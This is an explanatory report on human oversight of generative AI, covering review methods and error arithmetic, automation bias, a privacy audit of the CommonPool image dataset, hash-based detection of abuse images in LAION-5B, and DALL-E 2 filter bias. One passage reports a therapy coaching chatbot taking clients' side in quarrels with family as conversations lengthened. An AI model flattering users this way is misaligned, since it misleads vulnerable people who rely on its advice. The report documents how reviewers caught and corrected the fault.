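# Human Oversight of Generative AI: Reviewing Training Data, Bias, Outputs and Compliance

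## Where people check a generative model, and how to measure a check

A generative model is an AI system that produces text, images, code or other content in response to a request. The chatbot ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E are examples. Developers build such a model by gathering a very large body of material, much of it from the internet, and adjusting the model until it can produce similar material. They then train it further to give answers people find useful, test it and release it. The results are often good but sometimes false, biased or unsafe. Because users can ask for almost anything, developers can't list every possible failure beforehand. Companies, courts and lawmakers therefore rely on people to check what these systems learn and produce.

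Human oversight means any arrangement in which people monitor, check, correct or stop an AI system. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for it. Oversight must be deliberate, with particular people assigned to it and trained for it, and it succeeds when it makes harms less likely or less severe. An employee who watches a screen all day without the power to change anything on it cannot meet the second condition. Gaube and colleagues count such arrangements among the most serious failures, because the employee is responsible for preventing harm without the means to do it, and everyone else believes that a human is in control.

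### From the training data to the finished answer

People can first step in before the model exists. Developers choose which websites, books and image collections to use, then remove duplicates, illegal content and personal data (information that relates to an identifiable person). These collections are too large for anyone to review in full, so people mostly write the filters and check portions of what the filters let through. AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out steps by themselves, can now do some of the selecting. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) tests such agents and recommends treating the datasets they assemble only as candidates, which people or programs should review for representation, safety and licence compliance before training.

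Next, people rate the model's answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators (people paid to label data or rate model outputs, often through a contractor) compare answers, and the developer trains the model towards the ones they rate highly. An annotator's judgment therefore affects how the model answers everyone, and the model can learn to repeat a mistake that many annotators share.

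Before release, developers test the model for bias, for dangerous answers and for resistance to users who try to trick it. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American company Grow Therapy did this for an AI coach that its clients use between therapy sessions. Clinical psychologists wrote test conversations. In one, a simulated client asks for help with anxiety and only gradually reveals that they are taking more than the prescribed dose of a medicine. A second language model scored the coach's replies, and the company compared samples of those scores with human ratings. Licensed therapists also tried the coach, and a pilot with real clients followed.

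Once a model is in use, checking shifts to its outputs, and users do much of it. Chatbot companies warn that their products make mistakes and advise people to verify anything important. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this makes the user the overseer as well. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers who use coding agents, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers set limits before an agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the code afterwards.

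Compliance reviewers check whether the system as a whole complies with privacy law, contracts and the organisation's ethics rules. Gaube and colleagues illustrate the difference between these roles with a hospital example. A radiologist protects one patient by correcting an error in that patient's AI-generated report. To protect future patients, a system designer monitors the system over many reports and retrains it when its accuracy drifts, and a compliance officer reads patients' reports and can order the retraining.

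*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), treats live supervision as potentially the most consequential kind of oversight, because the operator can still act before an output takes effect. That argument is fair where each decision concerns one person's benefits or diagnosis. But a generative model with millions of users produces too many outputs for people to supervise them all live, so the main choice is how to divide human attention.

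### Approving, watching and sampling

The most demanding arrangement is a human in the loop, where a person must approve or correct each output before it takes effect. Many writers use the phrase far more loosely, for anything from labelling training data to a manager's theoretical right to overrule a hiring recommendation. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes a test that clears up most of the confusion, which is whether outputs still go out when the person is removed. If nothing goes out, the person was in the loop. If everything goes out as before, the person was *on* the loop, able to stop or redirect the process but not necessary to it.

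A well-known scale of automation places these two arrangements one step apart. At level five the computer acts if the human approves, and at level six it acts unless the human vetoes within a set time. Baum and Laux regard this as a difference in kind. Their view makes sense because if the human stops responding, the work stops at level five but all goes through at level six.

A gate still guarantees very little by itself. According to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a gate that people pass as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all". The usual cause is what Mitchell and colleagues, among others, call approval fatigue: an agent asks its user for permission so often that the user stops reading what they are approving.

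People on the loop can watch for exceptions, checking only the outputs that software or a complaint brings to their notice. Or they can audit by sampling, which means checking a random part of a collection and estimating the whole from it. If outputs are held until the review is over, the reviewer can still stop a bad one. Baum and Laux note that if the outputs have already gone out, the review can improve only the system's later behaviour. For example, the tutors in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* read records of students' conversations with an AI system from time to time and give feedback on answers the students have long since received.

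Grow Therapy combined these methods. While one language model wrote the coach's reply, another checked the client's message for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts. If a sign was serious, the system paused the conversation, displayed a crisis line and notified the client's therapist. A separate model later scored every conversation, and clinicians read some of them. They reviewed safety events first, then sampled low-scoring and unusually long conversations at a higher rate, and took a random sample of the unflagged ones. The system handled 352,649 conversations over about ten months.

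The clinicians found faults in both the coach and the safety model, which was unnecessarily sending clients with panic-like symptoms to crisis services. These were false alarms (correct items that a reviewer or tool marks as faulty), and the company changed the thresholds. The coach was taking the client's side in quarrels with friends and family, especially as conversations grew longer, so the company reduced how much of the earlier conversation it could draw on. Scult and colleagues report that both changes helped. All five authors have ties to Grow Therapy, three of them as employees, so this is a company's account of its own product, though a detailed one. Its most useful figure is that clinicians confirmed low quality about four times as often in flagged conversations as in unflagged ones. The flags evidently helped identify bad conversations, but this ratio doesn't measure how many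 went unflagged and unread.

### Why a page of text is harder to check than a score

Before generative models spread, people typically oversaw single predictions, such as that a scan showed a tumour or that an applicant was a high credit risk. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which deals with policing, explains that people could supervise such tools fairly well because each tool had one task and its makers had measured its accuracy on that task. An officer only had to decide whether the score made sense given everything else they knew about the case, and did not need to check how the tool worked.

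When a general-purpose model summarises the case file, it replaces the reading and thinking that would have familiarised the officer with the case. To check a summary of a 200-page file properly, the officer has to read the whole file, so the summary saves no time. The paper concludes that these tools deliver the promised automation only to the extent that people relax oversight. This seems about right for summaries and analyses, where the most likely fault is an omission. It is too strong as a general rule, because some outputs are much quicker to check than to produce. A lawyer, for example, can look up a citation in a minute or two.

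Mitchell and colleagues add that long text and code often have no single correct answer to compare them with. A text also makes many claims, any of which can be false. If a report makes twenty claims and each independently has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. Some of these falsehoods will be hallucinations, which are invented or false content that a model presents as fact. A hallucinated court case has a plausible name, date and docket number, so nothing in the wording shows that it is false.

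Reviewers under pressure look for something quicker to judge than whether an output is accurate. Studies reviewed by Mitchell and colleagues found that users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Some developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues took a passed software test as a guarantee that the code was correct, although a test covers only the cases its author thought of.

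With agents, what reviewers can find also depends on where in the process they check. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a user who approves an agent's general plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later command, and that an operator who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds. The survey therefore recommends measuring whether people detect faults, how well they intervene, how long they take and whether they can repair the damage, none of which can be judged from the presence of an approval button.

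### The errors that remain

A small formula shows what a check can achieve. Suppose a model produces N outputs, of which a share p contain an error. Reviewers read a share s of the outputs, chosen at random, and find a share c of the errors they come across. This last number is the catch rate: the share of the errors put before a reviewer that the reviewer finds. The model makes Np errors, a share s of them reaches a reviewer, and the reviewer removes a share c of those. So the reviewers remove Npsc errors on average, and the number that remains is

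Np(1 − sc).

Take 10,000 outputs with an error rate of 2%, which makes 200 errors, and suppose that reading one output takes three minutes.

| Share reviewed | Catch rate | Hours of review | Errors removed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 50 | 12 | 188 |
| 50% | 60% | 250 | 60 | 140 |
| 100% | 60% | 500 | 120 | 80 |
| 100% | 90% | 500 | 180 | 20 |

Reading a tenth of the outputs barely changes the result. One person would need about three months of full-time work to read them all, and 80 errors would still remain. The 60% catch rate is an assumption for this example; experiments have measured rates well above and well below it.

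Because s and c are multiplied, raising one can only partly make up for a low value of the other. With a catch rate of 60%, 80 errors remain even if every output is read once. Having a second reader check every output would take 1,000 hours and, if the two readers missed errors independently, would leave 32. Usually they don't miss errors independently, since an error that looks plausible to one reader tends to look plausible to the next.

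In each of the first three rows, reviewers spend about four hours and ten minutes for every error they find. In general, this time is the reading time divided by pc, so errors take longer to find as a model improves. If the error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, the reviewers need almost 42 hours to find one error, and a manager will start to wonder why they are needed, even if a single error could still do great harm. The total reviewing time also grows with N, and models can produce text and code much faster than any organisation can hire people to read it.

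Reviewers catch more errors when software flags suspect outputs than when they pick outputs at random. Suppose software flags 10% of the outputs and errors are four times as common among these as among the rest, roughly the ratio at Grow Therapy. The flagged outputs then contain about 62 of the 200 errors, and reviewers with the same 60% catch rate remove 37 of them in 50 hours, compared with 12 under random review. The other 138 errors are in outputs the software did not flag. Reviewers who read only flagged outputs would never learn of these errors, which is why they also need to read a random sample of unflagged outputs.

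The formula leaves out false alarms. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a problem of signal detection, the psychological study of how people tell a signal from noise. On this view, a catch rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a reviewer can raise both by becoming more suspicious. If the reviewers of all 10,000 outputs wrongly flag 5% of the 9,800 correct ones, they produce 490 false alarms along with the 120 errors they catch. About four in five flagged outputs are then correct, and someone has to separate them from the real errors.

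### How much a clean sample proves

Reviewers often want to know how good a collection is, and they can estimate this with little work by checking a random sample. If they find no faults in n random items, they can be 95% confident that the true fault rate is at most about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise take a short run of operations without complications as proof of safety. They credit the formula to Hanley and apply it to samples of more than 30.

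If the true fault rate is p, a random item is clean with probability 1 − p, and n random items are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper limit for p is the value at which all n items would be clean only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact solution, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. For 300 clean items, the exact limit is 0.99% and 3/n gives 1%.

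These calculations assume that reviewers never miss a fault. Veterinary researchers have long faced the same problem, because a blood test can miss an infected animal. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection* gives the chance that a random animal tests positive as the infection rate times the test's catch rate, plus a term for false alarms. If reviewers raise no false alarms, the chance that they flag a random item is the fault rate p times their catch rate c, so the limit on p after n clean items becomes 3/(nc). If they catch only 60% of faults, the limit after 300 clean items is about 1.7%. They would need 500 clean items to bring it back to 1%.

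Sampling is worth the time for the 10,000 outputs above. Checking 300 of them takes 15 hours. If the true error rate is 2% and reviewers catch 60% of errors, the chance of finding none is under 3%, so the organisation would almost certainly learn from the sample that the rate exceeds 1%. A manager can use the result to decide whether to release the outputs, retrain the model or have every output read, but checking the sample would remove only three or four of the 200 errors.

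The calculation depends on three assumptions, all of which are hard to meet in practice. One is that the sample is random, which rules out using the most recent 300 outputs or 300 that a safety filter picked out.

Errors must also be independent of one another, but a generative model tends to repeat the same fault when it receives similar requests. Drawing each item separately from the whole collection solves this problem for that collection. If reviewers instead draw 30 conversations and read ten answers in each, the 300 answers may carry little more information than 30 drawn separately. A clean sample from March also doesn't show that April's outputs are sound if the model or its users have changed in between.

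The last assumption is that reviewers raise no false alarms. A reviewer who wrongly marks one item in a hundred will mark about three of 300 perfect outputs as faulty, and the rule of three no longer applies. Checking each marked item again usually shows whether the fault is real. Where it cannot, *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes methods that set in advance how many positive results a healthy population may show.

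### Automation bias

Real catch rates depend on what the reviewer sees and for how long, whereas these calculations use a fixed rate. Scult and colleagues cite vigilance research in which even highly motivated people struggled to stay alert to rare events for more than half an hour. If reading every output tires the reviewers and their catch rate drops from 60% to 30%, they remove 60 errors in 500 hours, the same number they would have removed by reading half the outputs carefully.

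Besides fatigue, reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. The idea comes from aviation research in the 1990s, when computers were taking over more of the work in airliner cockpits. *Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, used the term for two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, people overlook a problem because the machine did not report it. In a commission error, they follow the machine's instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

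*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, measured how often people miss events that a computer aid fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong instructions. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they had to respond to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced the events and recommended what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right. On six events the aid stayed silent. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average and students without it missed 0.18, so they caught 59% and 97% respectively. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, which the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times out of six on average.

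Over all 100 events, though, the students with the aid did better, with about 89 correct responses against 84 for those without it. The aid helped them when it was right, which was most of the time, but made them worse at noticing when it was wrong. An organisation that looks only at the average will see the gain but miss the loss on the events where the aid was wrong, which are the ones that matter when a person's job is to catch the machine's mistakes.

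Professional training did not prevent errors in checking. Mosier and colleagues tested airline pilots, some of whom later "remembered" seeing confirming signals that had never appeared. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, did check more and make fewer errors, but this correlation was found after the fact and doesn't show that feeling accountable was the cause.

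*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that researchers later documented the same bias in doctors who use decision aids. Generative models could plausibly strengthen the bias, according to the review, because fluent, assured language can convey more confidence than the content deserves. None of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

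## A privacy audit of a training set with 12.8 billion images

DataComp CommonPool is a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images, which developers use to train AI models that connect pictures with text. Reviewing it by hand, at one second per image, would take one person about 2,000 years of full-time work, so the people who selected and cleaned the data left most of the privacy protection to software. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) tested how well that software had worked by searching a random thousandth of the collection. They found passports, credit cards and the résumés of real people, and estimated that the blurring tool had missed human faces in at least 100 million images.

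### How the curators built the collection

Samir Gadre and colleagues released CommonPool in April 2023 as raw material for experiments in selecting training data. They used snapshots from 2014 to 2022 by Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that archives web pages. From these they extracted the addresses of images and the alt text, a description that websites attach to an image for people who cannot see it, which they used as the caption. They downloaded 16.8 billion images and kept 12.8 billion after discarding those that automatic filters marked as sexual or toxic and removing duplicates of images in the tests they planned to use.

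CommonPool is a table of web addresses, captions and technical details such as image size. The curators published no images, so anyone who wants them runs a script that fetches each one from the website hosting it.

The curators warned in the dataset's documentation that it was "highly likely that there is sensitive data in the dataset". Their main safeguard was face blurring. A free program called SCRFD marked the position of each face it detected, and the download script blurs those areas unless the user turns blurring off. The table lists these positions, so a user can also use them to extract the faces. In the curators' own comparison, SCRFD found 90.5% of faces, while Rekognition, a commercial detector from Amazon, found 93.8%. About 24% of what SCRFD marked was not a face, compared with 14% for Rekognition. Models trained with and without blurring scored about the same on the curators'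 tests.

*DataComp* (2023), the curators' own paper, gave an early sign that the blurring was incomplete. It reports that models trained on the blurred images could still classify people's faces by race and gender far better than chance. The curators suggest a combination of reasons, including clues elsewhere in the picture, skin colour and faces the filter missed, but they did not measure how many it missed.

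People who wanted to stay out of the collection had two weak remedies. Hugging Face, the platform that hosts the table, works with a tool called Spawning that lets people search for their own content and ask for its removal, but they must first suspect that they are in the collection. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to stay away, but many began restricting AI companies this way only in 2023, after Common Crawl had taken the snapshots. The download script ignores these files, although it follows instructions attached to individual images.

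### Searching 12.8 million samples

In April 2025 Hong and colleagues downloaded the smallest version of CommonPool, which contains 12.8 million samples drawn at random from the full dataset. More than a fifth of the links failed, which left about 10 million images.

Much of the personal information in an image is text, such as on a scanned document, so the team first needed software to read it. They transcribed the text in 100 images by hand and tested four free text-recognition programs against the transcriptions. The best, PaddleOCR, recovered 68% of the words. They then ran Presidio, Microsoft's detector of personal information, on the captions and the extracted text. Presidio looks for patterns, such as a run of digits in the format of a credit card number, and for words that look like names. It flagged names in 1.3 million captions and in the text of 3.3 million images, and possible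 government identity numbers in 4,100 captions and 2,800 images.

Many of these were false alarms. For instance, Presidio had marked random strings of digits and letters as identity numbers or bank accounts. The team therefore used Presidio and keyword searches only to choose which items to inspect. For each question, they checked the relevant flagged items by eye and counted only those they could confirm.

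Presidio also misses personal details that don't fit its patterns, and the team limited their text analysis to English, so their counts are minimums.

The confirmed items included credit cards with names and security codes, driving licences, passports, US social security numbers and birth certificates. One image showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with a caption giving the child's full name and condition. Such pictures often came from news articles or blogs, so a parent may have agreed to their publication there. The team also found location tags in the metadata that cameras had added to 102,000 images, and examined 5,000 of these images more closely. About 29% of the tags gave a precise position, and around 6% of those images also had someone's full name in the metadata.

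### From 168 résumés to an estimate for the whole collection

The team counted résumés more carefully than any other type of document. They searched the text in the images for words such as "resume" and "cover letter", excluded obvious templates and then narrowed the matches by hand.

| Stage | Images left |
|---|---|
| Text in the image matches the search | 3,770 |
| Image downloads successfully | 3,634 |
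| Legible document, not visibly fake | 805 |
| Matched to a real person online | 168 |

In the last step, they looked for a LinkedIn profile or a news item with the same name and at least three identical details, such as a middle name, an employer's city or a graduation year. More than 800 documents looked real, though some press reports in 2025 gave that as the number validated. The 637 that weren't validated may well belong to real people who have private profiles or none.

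The sample is a thousandth of the collection, so 168 confirmed résumés suggest about 168,000 in total. The count would vary slightly between random samples, and for rare items its standard deviation is roughly its square root, here about 13. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard deviations, or about 25 résumés, either way. Scaled to the full collection, this gives the range of 142,000 to 194,000 in the first version of the paper by Hong and colleagues.

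The revised version uses a Bonferroni correction. When a paper reports several 95% intervals, the chance that at least one is wrong is more than 5%, and the correction widens each interval to bring that overall risk back to 5%. The new figures fit a correction for three intervals, the number of such estimates in the paper. Dividing the 5% by three raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.39, which makes the margin 31 and the range just under 137 to just over 199. Multiplying by 1,000 and rounding outwards gives the published estimate of 136,000 to 200,000.

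The interval accounts only for sampling error. Text recognition missed about a third of the words in the test images, and a search of the captions produced around 14,000 further matches, almost four times as many as the team had read. The team couldn't annotate them all. If these matches contained confirmed résumés at the same rate as the first group, the total would be nearly five times as high, but they may well include more templates and stock pictures, so their rate could be much lower.

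The estimate also counts images, not people. Twenty of the 168 résumés appeared on more than one image-hosting site. Hong and colleagues' legal analysis refers to "136,000 individuals' resumes", which their count does not support.

The contents of the 168 documents make the exact total less important. Most included contact details, and 112 included a postal address. Some listed a passport or driving licence number, a religion, a disability or a criminal record. Others named people besides the applicant, such as referees and the applicant's children, with dates of birth. Most of the images came from hosting services such as Pinterest and SlideShare, or from Bing, and it is often unclear whether the applicant had uploaded them.

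### The faces that the blurring tool missed

To test the blurring, the team ran Rekognition on 100,000 random samples and found 1,445 images in which it detected a face and SCRFD had not. People then checked all 1,445 and found human faces in 854, drawings or cartoons in 357 and no face in 234. If the rate of 854 per 100,000 holds for the whole collection, about 109 million images contain a missed face, with a corrected confidence interval of 100 to 119 million.

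This is again a minimum, because it leaves out faces that both programs missed and images in which SCRFD blurred one face but overlooked another. Most of the missed faces covered fewer than 400 pixels, the area of a square 20 pixels wide, and would be hard to recognise. But among the 854 images, 52 included a name in the picture or caption and 48 clearly showed a child under 13.

SCRFD had detected faces in about 25,000 of the 100,000 samples. If all those detections were correct, it missed about 3% of the images with faces, but some were false alarms, so the true rate is higher. In a collection of this size, that left faces unblurred in more than 100 million images, even though many human reviewers would be pleased with a miss rate of a few per cent.

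A smaller check gave a worse result. The team had found 142 samples whose text linked a full name with a sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity. Of these, 139 showed a face, but only 119 had the boxes that tell the script what to blur. The other 20, or 14%, would have shown an unblurred face with the person's name. These images were not a random sample, so the percentage may not hold for the rest of CommonPool. But people looked at all 139, whereas the larger check could find only the faces that Rekognition had detected. Even for the 119 with boxes, blurring offered limited protection because the name was still in the text.

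Hong and colleagues recommend that curators evaluate their cleaning tools before they release a dataset. This may take little human time, since a person who spent ten seconds on each of the 1,445 images in the face check would finish in about four hours. From a similar check, the curators could have learned that their tool would miss tens of millions of faces. They could then have tried a better detector or left out images of people.

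### Privacy law and the "publicly available" exemption

Everything in CommonPool was at some point accessible on the web, but whether that makes it free to use depends on which law applies. The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has no general exemption for published information. Anyone who processes personal data needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. They must also collect the data for a specified purpose, collect no more than that purpose requires, and not use it for incompatible purposes later.

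Hong and colleagues think a scraped training set fits these rules badly. Someone who posts a résumé to find a job has not agreed to its use in training an image model, and a developer would struggle to show that the model needs it. Sensitive information, such as health or religion, requires an even stronger justification. The GDPR makes an exception for details that people have clearly made public themselves, but the exception would not cover a journalist's photograph of someone else's illness.

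Privacy laws in California and Oregon exempt "publicly available" information, but unless it comes from government records or widely distributed media, a company must have a reasonable basis to believe that the person lawfully made it public. Hong and colleagues argue that a company cannot have such a basis when a program collects billions of items and nobody considers where each came from. For example, one social security number in the sample appeared on a military document that a social media account in the person's name had uploaded, but CommonPool had taken the image from a different site that held a copy. If the owner deleted the original, the copy would remain. Another website, which accounts for about 0.4% of CommonPool, or some 50 million images, now requires a login, and nobody can tell whether it did when Common Crawl visited.

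The curators have a reasonable case too. They released CommonPool for academic research and wrote that they did not condone its use in deployed products. The GDPR relaxes some duties for research with proper safeguards, and California's law applies only to businesses, so a university team may be outside it. CommonPool also lists the web addresses of images instead of the images themselves, which leaves websites some control. When a site takes a picture down, later users of CommonPool can no longer download it. When a person found their own medical photographs in LAION-5B, a similar collection, one of its creators replied that the website was responsible, since the curators "are not hosting any of these images".

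The dead links in the audit show that this protection is real, since websites had refused access in about a fifth of the failed downloads. But the table keeps the captions, including any names in them, after the pictures have gone, and users had already downloaded CommonPool and its smaller versions about 2.2 million times. The research defence is weaker, because the curators chose a licence that permits commercial use. They asked companies not to build products with the data but did not forbid it.

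Hong and colleagues are less consistent about the American exemption. They accept that parts of CommonPool, such as news photographs and public profiles, may qualify for it, but later conclude that the dataset does not. Their first, more cautious position seems right, since the exemption depends on how each item became public. But nobody can investigate the history of 12.8 billion items, so Hong and colleagues want legislators to reverse the burden of proof. Scraped data would then count as protected unless the company could show that the person intended unrestricted use.

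The companies that train models on the data face more legal risk under these laws than the curators do. Regulators in several countries have fined Clearview AI, which scraped photographs from social media to build a face-recognition database. A developer using CommonPool would also have to respond to deletion requests, which means finding one person's data among billions of samples. That person would have to send a separate request to every developer who had downloaded the data.

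### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B, released in 2022, holds about 5.8 billion links that LAION, a German non-profit organisation, collected in much the same way. It overlaps substantially with CommonPool, and parts of it were used to train the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. Researchers had long suspected that LAION-5B linked to child sexual abuse material (CSAM), but they could not search for such images and look at them, as Hong and colleagues did with résumés, because that is a crime in most circumstances.

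David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found a way to search for child sexual abuse material without viewing any images. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes the method, which combined lists of known images, searches for similar ones and machine-learning classifiers. It relied on hashes, short codes that a program computes from an image, somewhat like fingerprints. Child-protection organisations keep the hashes of images that their experts have confirmed as abuse. A computer can report any web image whose hash matches one of these without displaying it.

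Thiel described the steps in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. The main tool was PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that by default checked about five images a second. At that rate the full dataset would have taken almost 37 years, so the team began with the images that LAION's software had rated most likely to be unsafe. They sent the addresses of any matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may lawfully view child abuse images. The staff confirmed or rejected each match, and the researchers then searched LAION-5B for images resembling the confirmed ones. In one part of the dataset, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*, 27 matches led to 2,773 further results. The team also checked these with PhotoDNA. A classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn flagged possible abuse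 images that were on no list, and the Canadian experts reviewed those it rated most likely to be abuse.

404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that the investigation found 3,226 suspected items, of which outside experts validated 1,008. The remaining items may also have been genuine, since the experts sometimes could not tell a person's age from the picture. About 30% of the links that the team checked were already dead. Thiel guessed that the true total might be two to five times what the team had found.

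LAION had tried to keep child abuse images out with a classifier and a list of keywords. But Thiel pointed out that people who post these images rarely label them "underaged", a legal concept that an image model can hardly recognise. He thought LAION could have removed every known abuse image during collection by consulting a child-protection organisation. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, said it had filtered the LAION data before training on it, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023).

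LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, the following August. LAION (2024) reports comparing the dataset with 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, and with others that Thiel supplied. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that experts had validated. The matches from the three sources add up to more than that, 2,861, presumably because some images were on more than one list. LAION never opened the links, so it doesn't know how many still worked.

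A hash list can identify only known images, because an image is added only after someone has found it and an expert has examined it. More computing power can't remove this limit, since nothing in the hash of a new photograph of abuse distinguishes it from any other picture. LAION's search could also miss an altered copy of a known image, unless that copy was on a list too. LAION compared cryptographic hashes, which change completely if a single pixel does, whereas PhotoDNA uses perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone resizes or slightly edits a picture.

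LAION nevertheless calls 2,236 a strict upper bound and says it refutes claims of many thousands of such links. But the figure counts only links that matched what the partner organisations knew in July 2024, so it cannot show how many unknown images remain. The Stanford team called even its own larger count a "significant undercount", partly because the hash lists were incomplete, according to IT World Canada's *Scraped images of sexually abused children found in AI training database*.

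LAION did take one step against unknown images by removing every sample that scored above 0.95 on its classifier's scale of unsafe content and also had suspicious words in its text, about 65 million in all. It chose that threshold because nearly all the matches had scored above 0.99 and none had scored below 0.95. It removed roughly 29,000 samples for each link that matched a hash, and most were probably legal. Removing so many also made the matched links harder to identify. If LAION had deleted only those 2,236 links, anyone could have compared the old and new versions and obtained a list of addresses of abuse images.

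### When models choose and label the data

In both collections, models marked faces, scored images for unsafe content and judged whether captions suited their pictures, all work that annotators used to do. Models also select training data. In one experiment in *DataComp*, the curators scored every pair in CommonPool with CLIP, a model that measures how well text and image match, and kept the best 30%. A model trained on these 3.8 billion pairs recognised objects in a standard test with 76.4% accuracy, compared with 72.3% for a model trained on everything. CLIP scores don't measure privacy risk, so a sharp scan of a passport with the caption "passport" counts as an excellent match. AI agents that assemble whole datasets, like those in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, do even more of the selection.

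The models that label data have their own training sets, which also need checking. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection examined NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to build nudity detectors. According to the centre's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, hash matching and manual review found nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful material showing minors. The centre did not search for abuse images that were new to it. The rate of almost one image in a thousand is far higher than anyone has found in LAION-5B, although NudeNet is small enough for specialists to check much more thoroughly.

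The dataset had been available for download since June 2019. The centre found more than 250 academic works that cited it, used it or used a classifier trained on it. The centre examined 50 of them more closely and found that 13 had used the images and 29 had used the NudeNet classifier or model. After the centre sent a removal notice, the images it had identified disappeared from the site distributing the collection, but the notice could not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

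## Bias review in two image generators: DALL-E 2 and Gemini

Filtering harmful images out of a training set also changes which people appear in the images that remain. While preparing DALL-E 2 in 2022, OpenAI found that a filter against violent and sexual images had removed more images of women than of men. Two years later, Google tuned its Gemini app to show a varied range of people, and the app generated images of Black soldiers in Nazi uniform. Both companies had good reasons for their changes but introduced new biases by making them.

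### How a filter against sexual images removed women

OpenAI trained DALL-E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned images, far too many for people to sort. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how a team at OpenAI trained classifiers to sort them instead. For each forbidden category, the team wrote a specification, collected a few hundred images, some that fit it and some that did not, and trained a first classifier on them.

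People then labelled two more sets of images. The first set contained images that the classifier had just marked as violent or sexual. The team had set it to mark almost anything doubtful, so most of these were harmless, and training on the new labels reduced its false alarms. For the second set, the team took known violent or sexual images that the classifier tended to miss and searched the collection for similar ones.

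OpenAI preferred to remove too many images rather than too few, because teaching a model something new later is easier than removing what it has already learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images broke no rule.

To check the effect of the filtering, the team trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on all the images and one on the filtered set. The filtered version produced less explicit content. But when asked for "a ceo", the unfiltered version drew more men than women, and the filtered version drew almost only men. OpenAI suggests that the original images may have shown women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers may have been biased despite efforts to prevent it.

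The team then counted words in the captions. Filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and "man" by 6%, a difference that looks too small to explain the pictures of chief executives. If the two words had been equally common before, "woman" would still make up about 48% of their combined mentions. The loss may have been larger in captions about chief executives, but OpenAI gives no separate count for those. An average over a whole collection can hide a strong effect on one kind of request, and the team had first noticed the problem by looking at generated pictures.

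### Giving the remaining images more weight

OpenAI corrected the imbalance by making some of the remaining images count more in training. It illustrates the method with cats and dogs. Suppose a collection has 1,000 pictures of each, and a filter removes half of the cats and three-quarters of the dogs. A model trained on the remaining 500 cats and 250 dogs would draw too many cats. During training, the model is adjusted to reduce its error on each picture, so counting errors on dogs double has the same effect as showing it every dog twice.

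In a real dataset nobody can list every kind of picture that a filter has made rarer. OpenAI therefore trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, using equal numbers from each. The weight of an image is

w = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image).

If the classifier gives an 80% chance that an image came from the unfiltered collection, its weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. In the example, dogs make up 1/2 of the unfiltered collection and 1/3 of the filtered one, so the chance that a given dog came from the unfiltered collection is (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6, and its weight is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The same calculation gives each cat a weight of 0.75. The 250 dogs then count as 375 images, and so do the 500 cats, which restores the balance.

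This classifier has to be fairly crude. If it learned exactly which images the filter removes, it would classify all the remaining images as kept and give them the same weight, which would correct nothing. OpenAI used a simple classifier that could recognise only broad categories.

With the new weights, one of the two words was 1% rarer than in the original captions and the other 1% more common. The retrained model also behaved much more like the model trained on unfiltered data on the examples that had worried the team.

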